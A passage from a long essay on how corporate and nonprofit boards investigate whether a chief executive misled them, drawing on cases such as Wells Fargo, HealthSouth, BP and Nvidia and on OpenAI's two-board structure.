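The investigators had refused to guarantee witnesses anonymity. One witness withheld details after failing to get a promise that their name would be kept from the public and from Tessier-Lavigne. Another, who had witnessed internal discussions at Genentech, refused to talk at all. Filip told The Stanford Daily that he didn't believe the policy had hampered access to sources, and the report named none of them publicly.

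The refusal to promise anonymity was probably right, but readers needed to know that it was one reason some people wouldn't speak. Filip disclosed that they had refused, but not this reason. The report also omitted an allegation about another paper from Tessier-Lavigne's time at Genentech, which Yang had learned of from an email in February. Filip declined to comment on what the report left out. Investigators may have good reasons not to pursue an allegation, but if they don't list it as unresolved, readers will assume they covered everything.

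### Wells Fargo and the number the directors asked for

In September 2016, Wells Fargo incurred $185 million in penalties for opening 1.5 million bank accounts and issuing 565,000 credit cards without customers' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017). The independent directors investigated the bank's whole sales culture, but part of their inquiry concerned candor toward the board.

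In May 2015, the board's Risk Committee received a presentation disclosing that the retail division had dismissed 230 employees over sales practices. The committee had expressly asked for the division-wide total, which was far higher, but the presentation left it out. The directors believe this misinformed them. The presentation resembles the half-truth about the laboratory's approval in the invented case, since a director who checked the 230 dismissals might have found records of every one.

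The report found that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, and her risk officer had kept information about the number of dismissals from the board. It also found that they had probably wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms, rather than to encourage misconduct. The directors disclosed in a footnote that Tolstedt had declined an interview on her lawyer's advice. They found cause to dismiss her, and she lost stock options worth about $47 million.

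Readers can also use the published figures to check the directors' account of their own conduct. The directors wrote that they first learned in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over several years. But they also recorded that the board's audit committee had received figures in May 2016 of 1,327 dismissals for 2014 and 960 for 2015. The total, 2,287, was about ten times the number the Risk Committee had heard a year before. So four months before the penalties, some directors had good reason to think the problem was much larger than management had suggested.

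The directors were partly investigating themselves. A background paper for the California State Assembly noted that one of the four, Enrique Hernandez, chaired the Risk Committee. The four concluded that the board should have centralized risk control sooner, demanded more concrete plans from management, and pressed the chief executive, John Stumpf, harder to replace Tolstedt. Their criticisms did not include a failure to follow up on the total that the Risk Committee had requested but not received. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, wrote that the report had "failed miserably" to find the root causes, prevent a repetition or restore trust. That seems too harsh, because much of the evidence for criticizing the board comes from the report itself.

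### Did publication change the outcome?

Publication mattered a good deal at the World Bank because Georgieva had left and the Bank could no longer remove her. It put the evidence before the public as well as her new employer, the IMF. She kept her job, but the IMF reviewed its own safeguards. In June 2022, it promised to consider measures to protect complainants while an investigation is still open (IMF, 2022). It also promised to let its ombudsperson and mediator handle claims that management or the board had unduly influenced staff.

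Tessier-Lavigne resigned even though the panel had cleared him of misconduct. He said he expected debate about the report and that Stanford needed a president "whose leadership is not hampered by such discussions". If the trustees had published only a statement of confidence, he might well have stayed.

The Wells Fargo report came out after the main decisions. Stumpf had resigned six months earlier, and three days before the release, the directors decided to take back another $28 million from him. Shareholders could read the report before they voted on the directors two weeks after its release, but it can't have caused the best-known recommendation to vote against them. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reported that ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, had opposed 12 of the 15 directors the week before the report came out.

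Three cases can't establish how often publication makes a difference. Boards that publish may also be the ones that were already prepared to act.

### What a public summary should contain

A company needn't publish a hundred pages, but it does need to publish enough for readers to tell what the investigators decided about each accusation and what might have biased them. The three reports suggest eight items to publish, though none covers all eight well. The table compares these items with what OpenAI published in March 2024.

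| Item | What the three reports offered | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate, including the standard of proof | WilmerHale listed the World Bank's three questions, but no standard of proof | Partly: the events around the dismissal, with no list of questions and no standard |
| Committee members and their ties to the subject | Stanford and Wells Fargo named the members but did not set out their ties | No: neither names nor ties |
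| Lawyers and their ties | Wells Fargo called its law firm independent without explaining how it knew | Partly: the firm's name, but no ties |
| Evidence reviewed, missing and refused | WilmerHale disclosed that the Bank had wiped former employees' phones; Wells Fargo disclosed Tolstedt's refusal | Partly: totals for documents and interviews, but nothing on gaps or refusals |
| Each allegation, with a finding | Stanford's panel gave findings on the twelve papers | No |
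| The subject's reply | WilmerHale included denials by Georgieva and Djankov | No |
| Limits | Stanford's panel explained that some old data was unavailable and that it had not reviewed his other papers | No |
| Actions taken | Wells Fargo listed dismissals, lost pay and changes to the board's committees | Yes: new directors, policies, committees and a hotline |

OpenAI fully covered one of the eight items. It had already named Taylor and Summers as the committee in December 2023, in an update to the message from Altman and Taylor, but the summary left out their names and how they had come to join the board.

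OpenAI wrote that "many" employees had cooperated, which leaves open whether anyone important refused. It did not say whether WilmerHale had interviewed Altman. The firm probably did, since it interviewed executives and members of the old board, and he was both. Leaving out his response was odd, because WilmerHale had criticized the old board for not giving him a chance to respond.

The most serious omission is the list of allegations with findings. An entry needn't be long. In the invented case of the untested model, it might read:

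> On June 12 the chief executive told five directors that an outside laboratory had approved the model. The laboratory had approved only an earlier version. Based on an email she had written the day before, the committee finds that she probably knew this. She replies that she believed the earlier approval still applied.

The entry relies on an existing email and a reply the chief executive wrote for publication, so it discloses nothing from the privileged interviews. If the committee couldn't decide whether she knew, it would say so in the third sentence.

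### Defamation, privacy and secrets

A company's lawyers may warn that the executive will sue for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against. In the United States, a chief executive famous enough to count as a public figure would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Winning is easier for less prominent people and for those who sue in some other countries, including England.

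But a short charge without examples, like the one the old OpenAI board made against Altman, can also damage a reputation. A finding that gives dates, claims no more than the evidence supports, and appears beside the executive's reply should be easier to defend than a general verdict on her character. The board should also check whether it has agreed not to criticize the executive, and get legal advice for every country where she might sue.

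Staff privacy is a stronger objection, because publication can harm people who did nothing wrong. Machen and colleagues heard that some World Bank employees still feared retaliation from Djankov more than a year after he had left. The investigators' report refers to most staff by job title instead of by name. Job titles hide people's identities from outsiders but not from colleagues, and at a small AI company everyone knows who the head of safety is. The sample entry avoids the problem by mentioning no witness. When a passage has to mention one, the committee should show it to the witness before publication and ask whether it identifies them.

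Senior officers who made the disputed decisions have less claim to anonymity. Wells Fargo's directors named Shelley Freeman, a regional president who had pressed her staff for sales, and quoted her emails. They would have had little reason to name or quote the branch employees who worked under that pressure.

AI companies also have secrets worth protecting, such as model designs and security flaws that an attacker could use, but a finding about candor rarely depends on them. For example, the committee can disclose that intruders copied files in May and that the June board papers didn't mention the copying, without explaining how the intruders got in. If the committee removes something for security reasons, it should mark the gap and give the full version to a regulator that can keep it confidential. It can also have an outside security expert read both versions and confirm publicly that the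 missing passages contain only technical secrets and nothing that would change the findings.

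## What to do with the executive before and after the findings

An investigation of a chief executive can take months, and somebody has to run the company in the meantime. If she stays in charge, the directors must keep making decisions based on what she tells them, even though they may not believe her. If she steps aside, many people will assume the board has already found her guilty.

### Four interim options

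| Option | Evidence | Witnesses | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in post with limits | She may delete or rewrite records that the committee hasn't copied | They still work for her, so some will hold back | Least disruption, but the board needs a second source for what she tells it |
| Paid leave | The company can cut off her access, and as an employee she must still cooperate | They can talk more freely, though they may expect her back | It needs an acting chief executive, and outsiders may read leave as guilt |
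| Resignation | The company keeps its own records but may lose her cooperation | They have less to fear, unless she might return | A quick exit, but the inquiry may lapse |
| Dismissal | She may stop cooperating and sue, after which each side can demand documents | Some will talk, and others may campaign for her | A clear decision, if staff and investors accept it |

Whether the executive stays in her role during the investigation should depend mainly on what harm she could do before it ends and whether the board can prevent that harm while she stays.

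In the hypothetical case of the untested model, the complaint concerns one release, and the committee has already copied the executive's mailbox. She could probably stay in her job under written limits. The laboratory would send its results straight to the directors, and the company secretary would assemble the board book without her edits. She would not take part in the next release decision or discuss the inquiry with witnesses. These limits work because the directors know which facts to check. If the complaint covered many subjects over two years, they would have to check nearly everything she told them, and paid leave would be more practical.

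Putting an executive on leave can create legal problems. Many executives' contracts let them resign for "good reason", with full severance, if the company takes away their duties, so a lawyer should read the contract before the directors vote. A chief executive who sits on the board may also remain a director while on leave, because a Delaware board can dismiss an officer but generally only shareholders can remove a director. Her contract can solve this in advance by requiring her to resign from the board when she stops being chief executive.

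Resignation is often the simplest option to agree on, but it can easily leave the company with no findings, because anyone who wants to move on can argue that the problem has gone. The board usually can't stop an executive from resigning, but it can withhold any severance it doesn't already owe until she has answered the committee's questions and the committee has reported.

### Announcing an inquiry without deciding it

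Directors who announce an investigation usually want to calm people, and they may promise a result they don't yet have. Lawyers call this prejudgment. It damaged a committee at HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company, in *Biondi v. Scrushy* (2003).

In August 2002, HealthSouth announced that a change in Medicare payments would cut its yearly earnings by about $175 million, and its stock roughly halved within days. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had sold about $74 million of stock in May. In July he had repaid a $25 million loan from the company with shares valued at the old, higher price. Shareholders sued, alleging that he had known what was coming. HealthSouth set up a special litigation committee and asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to pause the suit while the committee investigated.

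The company had also hired a law firm to look into the trades. That October it announced that the firm had cleared Scrushy of knowing about the Medicare change when he sold. The committee's chair publicly welcomed the result, although his committee was still supposed to be examining the same trades. Vice Chancellor Strine, who would later decide the *Oracle* case, refused to pause the suit. He was troubled by committee members' personal ties to Scrushy and by the chair's statement, which gave shareholders little reason to trust the committee's investigation.

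Two months after the ruling, the SEC accused HealthSouth and Scrushy of overstating earnings by at least $1.4 billion. Scrushy denied knowing about the fraud. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2005, but in 2009 an Alabama judge held him liable for about $2.9 billion in a shareholder suit. The law firm had looked at stock sales, not the accounts, but directors who had just vouched for him would still have found it awkward to open a wider inquiry.

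A board can prejudge against the executive too, for instance by announcing that she is on leave "because of serious dishonesty". A safer announcement would be:

> The board has received an allegation about the accuracy of information that management gave it. Three directors, named below, are investigating with outside lawyers and have reached no conclusions. The chief financial officer will run the company while they work.

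Customers and regulators may need more reassurance than this, particularly if they fear that someone has stolen secrets. The board can tell them what it has done, such as cutting off a person's access or hiring a security firm, without predicting what the investigators will find.

### Nvidia: thirteen months of denials, then six days

Nvidia supplies more than 80 percent of AI chips, and its co-founder Jensen Huang had led it since 1993. In the autumn of 2025, the New York Times asked Nvidia about Megaspeed, a Singapore data center firm that had bought more than $2 billion of Nvidia technology, and about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, who had led Megaspeed. In October, the Times reported that Megaspeed was under investigation for smuggling chips into China. Jensen Huang maintained for 13 months that the relationship was only business, according to Business Standard's *The secret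 Jensen Huang kept for more than a year* (2026), a reprint of the Times' account.

In late October 2026, the Times reported that American intelligence showed Alice Huang secretly working with China's main spy agency. Jensen Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset, PBS News reported in December. On November 6, the Financial Times cited US officials who said the relationship had been romantic. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, confronted Jensen Huang at his house, and he admitted the affair. Most directors still didn't want to take a public position until Teter told them they had to act, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times' *Whatever. I don't care* (2026).

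On Sunday, November 8, Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation "in light of recent reporting" that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. In the same statement, the directors expressed confidence in him and wrote that they had "no reason to believe that either national security or NVIDIA secrets were compromised". YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that they had not yet hired anyone to investigate. This is close to what happened at HealthSouth. The directors may have meant only that they had seen no evidence of a leak, but readers would probably have taken the statement as a conclusion. The same day, in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, Huang apologized to staff for having been unfaithful to his wife.

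Nvidia announced that on November 10 its independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. The next day the Times reported a second relationship, with an executive who reported to Huang. The directors met remotely that night. *Jensen Huang's fate hangs on Nvidia's board after overnight meeting* (Stanciuc, 2026) estimates that the company had lost about $600 billion in market value by then.

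Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on the morning of November 12. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became chair. The stock fell by as much as 16 percent in early trading, according to *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job* (Patel, 2026). YAC News reported that the company's securities filing gave no reason for the departure and didn't mention the investigation.

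Jones gave a reason when he opened the quarterly earnings call on November 17. He told investors that Huang had resigned after disclosing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", and that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Kahl (2026) quotes both remarks in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*.

### Where the reports of lying came from

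Reports that the directors cared more about lying than about the affairs come mainly from one Wired article. Wired's sources were two people who knew of private discussions among Jones and other directors, according to 凤凰网's *美媒曝光黄仁勋被董事会罢免的主要原因* (2026), a summary by a Chinese news site. They said that directors had asked Huang about Alice Huang after the October 2025 report, and that he had denied anything improper. One said that national security was important and still under investigation, but that the main reason for removing him was lying.

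The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026) repeated Wired's account, so it isn't a second source for the denials. It also reported that Jones told staff at a meeting on November 18 that Huang's personal conduct and lack of candor had made the board's acceptance of his resignation inevitable. That is stronger evidence of the board's thinking than an anonymous quotation, because Jones was willing to be identified.

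Other reporting supports part of the story. Bloomberg's sources also said that Huang had denied the affair when people at Nvidia questioned him, starting in late 2025, and the Times reported that he stuck to his account until he confessed to Teter. Neither report establishes that he lied to the directors in person. A false answer to Teter could still have misled them, because Teter was the board's secretary as well as the company's chief lawyer.

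Wired's sources talked while directors were trying to end speculation that Huang might return, which gave people close to the board a motive to stress his dishonesty. Huang's spokesman told Wired that Huang had resigned voluntarily and declined to comment further. But Huang has admitted the affair, so his earlier denials were untrue. The directors had a good reason to want to know about it, because Alice Huang had led a customer that investigators suspected of smuggling Nvidia's chips.

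### The reinstatement

The campaign for Huang's return grew quickly. Elon Musk lobbied for it, and on November 20 Paul Graham, who founded the start-up incubator Y Combinator, posted, "Everyone in tech thinks the board made a huge mistake. Except the board." He added that the directors weren't in tech, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). That was unfair to several of them. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Jones and another long-serving director had been senior executives at Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, and that two more were venture capitalists who invested early in Nvidia. The founders backing Huang knew a good deal about his value to the industry, but few could have known what he had told his board.

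President Trump told CNBC that he had been "speaking to the board directly and indirectly", and Semafor reported that he dialed into a board meeting to argue for Huang, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026). Huang later testified that he had spoken twice with Trump before returning, and once with Vice President Vance, who offered the directors access to the administration.

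Kahl reported that the directors voted unanimously on November 22 to reinstate Huang, five days after ruling out his return. They announced the decision the next morning. Nvidia wrote that the board was "satisfied" about his candor and his fitness to run the company after "a series of discussions and meetings with Mr. Huang". The board was also confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no national security risk. The committee's investigation would "proceed to conclusion", and Huang had promised to cooperate.

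Nolan reported that the stock was up about 34 percent by midday. Patel, whose organization works with union pension funds, sees the jump as evidence that investors were "dazzled by hype". They may instead have made a sensible guess that Nvidia would earn more with Huang, and with the president's goodwill, than without. Either way, investors hadn't seen the evidence, so the price doesn't help establish whether he was candid, though it does help explain the pressure on the board. Jones held about seven million shares, worth roughly $1.5 billion in June, and a 16 percent fall from that value would cost him about $240 million on paper.

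### What the committee was investigating and what the board had decided

By November 23 the directors had announced answers to several questions, while the committee had published no findings on any of them.

| Question | What the board announced | Is it within the committee's inquiry? |
|---|---|---|
| Did a foreign intelligence effort compromise secrets or national security? | November 8: "no reason to believe" so | Probably; the board ordered the inquiry because of reports of such an effort |
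| Would Huang's return be a security risk? | November 23: no, based on government input | Not announced |
| Was he candid with the directors? | November 18: a lack of candor contributed to his departure. November 23: "satisfied" | Not announced |
| Did he break the code of conduct? | November 17: his behavior was inconsistent with it. November 23: not addressed | Not announced |

The word "satisfied" probably meant that the directors believed Huang had now told them everything, since a finding that he was candid all along would contradict Jones's remarks to staff and Huang's own confession. But they had reached that belief by talking to him, and their announcement mentioned no documents or other witnesses on this point. If he had misled them for a year, his assurances were weak evidence that he had stopped.

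The board has a reasonable defense. Its members knew what Huang had told them in 2025 and could judge his new account for themselves. The company had lost enormous value and had no obvious successor, so they may have judged it better off with a flawed executive than without him. They could have said so openly, announcing that he had misled them and that they were reinstating him anyway, on stated conditions. Instead, they announced a favorable view of his candor before their investigators had reported.

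Kahl asks whether the directors could realistically remove Huang again after the president campaigned for his return and the stock surged. If they couldn't, the inquiry can no longer affect the most important decision, whether Huang keeps his job. It could still lead to lost pay, tighter controls or corrections to what Nvidia told regulators. In the New York Times, the Columbia law professor Eric Talley described the reinstatement as a decision to "roll the dice" on what the investigators would find.

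### The December hearings

House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Two days later he testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee. He acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, after earlier saying there was no evidence of it, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his prepared statement, he said the company had not knowingly sold advanced chips to any firm that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

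In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all records on the matter, even tangential ones. Another senator proposed subpoenaing the whole board, and Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, agreed to consider it.

Huang also testified, "The board did not ask me to leave," and gave his relationship with an employee as his reason for resigning. Semafor reported that at least one director had urged him to resign before the November 11 meeting, and one of its sources said he was warned to prepare his resignation or possibly be fired, according to Raw Story's *Insiders sharply undercut MAGA-friendly CEO's blockbuster testimony* (2026). Bloomberg had earlier reported that he had no choice but to resign. Huang's statement could still be literally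 true if directors pressed him individually and the board never voted to ask. Kim can easily investigate this because the directors who hired him know what happened. The inquiry is awkward for them because they announced ten days before the hearing that they were satisfied with Huang's candor.

As of December 4, the investigation was continuing and Nvidia had published no findings, but the company had already weakened one of its promised safeguards. When the board reinstated Huang, it announced that a new chief compliance officer would report to a committee of directors. The company then decided the officer would report partly to Huang, according to The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026), a Reuters report. An executive under investigation shouldn't supervise the person who checks whether the company follows the rules.

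John Busenbark, a business professor at Notre Dame, thought the board would most likely dismiss Huang, but Bill Birmingham, head of research at the investor Rex Financial, saw very little chance of any change before the committee reported. The directors face election in June 2027.

### What two boards paid for accepting assurances

McDonald's directors relied on their chief executive's word about his own conduct before Nvidia's did. In October 2019, the company learned that its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, had exchanged sexual messages with an employee. He told the company's lawyers that there had been no other such relationships. The lawyers searched his phone, from which he had deleted messages, but not his emails on the company's server. The board dismissed him without cause, so he kept stock awards worth tens of millions of dollars.

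In July 2020 an anonymous tip led McDonald's to search its server, where it found photographs that its former chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, had sent from his work account to his personal one. The company sued him, alleging that he had had sexual relationships with three employees in the year before he left and had approved a stock grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for one of them. Easterbrook replied that the company already had the evidence on its server when it agreed to his severance, so it couldn't claim he had deceived it. In December 2021 he settled, apologized, and returned cash and stock then worth more than $105 million.

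McDonald's recovered the money only after 16 months in court. The 2020 search would have found the same emails if it had been done in 2019.

In May 2022, an anonymous complaint alleged that Bernard Looney, chief executive of the oil company BP, had been in relationships with colleagues. He disclosed a small number from before he became chief executive. The board found no breach of its rules and accepted his assurances about past relationships and future conduct. New allegations arrived in September 2023, and he resigned, acknowledging that he had not been "fully transparent".

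After Looney resigned, BP finished its inquiry before deciding on his pay. In December the board concluded that he had knowingly misled it with inaccurate and incomplete assurances in July 2022. It ended his notice period immediately and announced that he would forfeit up to £32.4 million. Looney said he was disappointed with how the matter had been handled.

BP's board was wrong to rely on Looney's answers, but it had asked for assurances specific enough to compare with later evidence. It also had not yet paid much of his compensation when that evidence arrived. A board that asks for an assurance should get it in writing, list the exact questions, and have the executive acknowledge that a false answer is grounds for dismissal and loss of pay. It should also check the answers against the company's emails, travel records and expenses. In the invented case, the chief executive might sign a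 list of every model released without a laboratory's approval, and the directors could compare her list with the laboratory's.

### When staff or investors can reverse the decision

A board has the legal power to remove a chief executive, but staff, investors, customers or politicians may be able to make the company impossible to run until she returns. OpenAI's old board gave way under pressure from staff and investors within five days of dismissing Altman, and Nvidia's board gave way within eleven days of accepting Huang's resignation. Directors should assume this could happen to them and prepare for it before they act.

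A board most urgently needs to prepare an interim leader. Nvidia had a capable one in Kress, but around 60 executives had reported directly to Huang, and he testified that the company had no system for designating an heir. A board should choose its emergency successor in calm times and give that person experience running large parts of the business. Before announcing a removal, it should show the successor enough of the evidence to decide whether they can defend the decision, so that if they can't, the directors find out in private. The directors also need a second candidate in case the first joins the campaign to bring the chief executive back.

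A communications plan should put the main reason in the first announcement. Nvidia's reasons came out piecemeal. The November 12 filing gave none, misconduct was cited on the 17th and a lack of candor on the 18th, and anonymous sources alleged a year of lying soon afterward. By then the founders' campaign was well under way. The announcement should name at least one false statement if the board can prove it, and tell staff what will happen to their pay, their stock and any planned share sale. One director should answer questions, and the others should refer callers to that person.

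Key partners need notice too. At an AI company these include the main cloud supplier, the largest customers and investors, and perhaps a government agency that relies on its models. The board should call them shortly before the announcement, explain who is in charge and confirm that existing contracts continue. If the company is listed, US securities rules generally forbid it to give important news to selected investors first unless they agree to keep it confidential. When a partner or an official objects, the directors should ask for any new facts about the allegation and write down the reply. An objector's opinion that the company needs its founder may help the board judge how much harm removing him would do, but it isn't evidence that he told the truth.

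The chief executive's contract can help if the board negotiates it years in advance. It should:

- require her to give interviews and hand over company records and devices for two years after she leaves;
- define cause to include knowingly misleading the board or its investigators;
- suspend severance and the vesting of stock while an inquiry is open;
- let the company treat a resignation as a dismissal for cause if it later finds that cause existed;
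- allow the company to recover pay if she obtained it, or her exit terms, by misleading the board.

Withholding pay is much easier than getting it back. Companies listed on US exchanges must recover certain bonuses after correcting their accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong, but lying to directors doesn't trigger that rule. California also limits employers' ability to take back wages they have already paid. AI companies in the state should therefore defer a substantial part of the chief executive's pay and make it conditional on candor.

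A founder may refuse these terms, and a young company may not be able to insist. The company could at least ask for the definition of cause and the duty to cooperate, which place little burden on an honest executive.

### Matching the outcome to the findings

When the committee reports, the directors must decide what to do about the executive and about any decision they made on false information. If she misled them about a safety test, they should vote again on the release, whether or not she keeps her job. In the invented case, they might withdraw the model until the laboratory has tested it.

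| Finding | Usual response | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Her statement was true | Announce that as clearly as the allegation was known | Restore anything suspended |
| False, but an honest mistake | Correct the record and fix the process that produced the error | No change |
| False, and she should have checked | Written warning, and written confirmation from the responsible manager in future | Reduce the bonus |
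| False, but the evidence doesn't establish what she knew | Record it as unresolved and add checks; the board may still end her employment without cause | Severance as the contract provides |
| She knowingly misled the board on a minor matter | Formal reprimand, or removal if it is part of a pattern | Cut or cancel the bonus |
| She knowingly misled the board on something it needed for a decision | Removal, unless the board can give a strong reason to keep her | Withhold severance and unvested stock if the contract allows |
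| She destroyed evidence, punished witnesses or lied to the investigators | Removal, even if the original allegation fails | The same, and recover pay where possible |

The last row applies even if the committee clears the executive of the original charge. An executive who lies to investigators has misled the board during the inquiry, and if she stays, the directors can't rely on any later inquiry.

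Some directors will want to keep an executive who knowingly misled them, because she is exceptionally good at the job or because removing her would wreck the company. That can be a defensible business judgment. They should then publish the finding with their reason for keeping her, so that nobody takes the decision to mean she was honest. They should also attach conditions that don't depend on trusting her. The chair should be independent of her, and the heads of safety, finance and compliance should report to the directors as well as to management. Only a vote of the independent directors should be able to change those arrangements. After a year, someone outside management should compare what she told the board with the company's records, and the directors should decide again whether to keep her.

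## Who can check the board of a nonprofit or hybrid company

Delaware judges found the faults in the iGov and Sutherland investigations only because shareholders had sued, and a nonprofit has no shareholders. Suppose a nonprofit's directors ask a friend of the chief executive to look into an allegation, get a reassuring phone call two weeks later, and announce their full confidence in the executive. Perhaps nobody could bring a derivative suit over that, and without a suit there would be no special litigation committee or Zapata review. Elon Musk ran into this problem when a judge dismissed the derivative claims he brought on the OpenAI nonprofit's behalf.

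The gap is narrower in a hybrid company because the business has shareholders who can sue if an executive deceives the business's board. But they can't sue just because the nonprofit's board heard the same false statement and investigated it badly.

### Who can act for a charity

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to sue, so the state attorney general represents them. For OpenAI's nonprofit, the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

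California's attorney general is primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out that this authority extends to nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in the state. Under section 12588 of the state's Government Code, the attorney general can order people to testify under oath and produce documents, to find out whether a charity is carrying out its purpose. Delaware's attorney general can sue a charity's directors for breaching their duties, and can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers.

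These are strong powers, but each office has a small staff to oversee many charities. A board generally doesn't have to tell the state that someone has accused its chief executive of lying, and if no money is missing, the state may have more urgent cases. Outsiders can ask the attorney general to act but can't force action. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

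A fellow director may be able to sue. California's statutes let a single director of a charity sue the others for self-dealing or breach of charitable trust. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who has sued can continue after losing her seat, so her colleagues can't end the case by declining to reelect her. Those statutes are written for California corporations, but OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director bring a derivative suit, partly because shareholders could protect the company. A charity's director could fairly argue that this reason doesn't apply, since a charity has no shareholders. Even without a right to sue, a Delaware director can usually read the organization's records and most of its legal advice, and can take concerns to the attorney general.

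Some charities, such as professional societies, have voting members, who can usually bring derivative suits. At many others, the directors choose their successors. If a Delaware nonprofit's documents don't define its members, the statute treats the people entitled to elect the directors as members, so a director might also be able to sue as a member.

Donors normally have no say once they have given the money. The main exception is a donor who attached an enforceable condition. In 2005 a California appeals court let a foundation that had given $1 million for a professorship at UCLA sue over whether the university had kept to the terms. A suit like that concerns how a charity used a gift, so a chief executive's statements to directors would come up only incidentally.

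### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The directors of this kind of for-profit company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute, shareholders can sue to enforce that balance only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, owning $2 million worth of shares is also enough.

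For a private company worth $500 billion, about OpenAI's value when it restructured, a 2 percent stake is worth $10 billion. If the same company were listed, a $2 million stake, or 0.0004 percent, would be enough. The difference may soon matter. Anthropic filed publicly in October 2026 to list its shares, and OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft filing in June without deciding on timing, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. People who own no shares can't use section 367.

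A suit over candor probably wouldn't have to meet Section 367's ownership threshold. A claim that an officer deceived the board is an ordinary claim of breach of duty, which a shareholder of any size who held stock at the time can bring derivatively. Section 367 would apply if the plaintiffs argued instead that the directors kept a dishonest executive because they gave profit too much weight. That would be hard to prove, since experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think companies of this kind have wide leeway to decide how to measure their benefit to society.

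### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 percent of it, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares. Under the memorandum with California, the Foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to surrender the sole right to appoint them.

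The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues. The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security.

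That right is limited in a candor case because Kolter sees what OpenAI Group's directors see. If an executive leaves a failed test out of their papers, it is missing from his too. The memorandum has no clause on internal investigations, but a different clause may be more useful to an investigator. It requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation access to the employees and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The clause was probably written with research and grants in mind, but a committee of the Foundation could cite it to get interviews and records.

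Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal. The nine include Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for the Foundation to have a second director who isn't on the Group's board.

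The critics say this meets "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The OpenAI Foundation says the appointment strengthens its governance, and describes Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Both accounts can be true. OpenAI has the two such directors it promised, and they could carry out an investigation, but nine people who sit on both boards would outvote them on how to respond to it.

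The critics are wrong that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly, although it refers to a 2024 board resolution on the committee's powers that may do so. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days, so the episode arguably supports Weissman's argument.

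### Who would investigate an executive on both boards?

If someone alleged that OpenAI's chief executive told both boards that a safety test was complete when it wasn't, three bodies could investigate.

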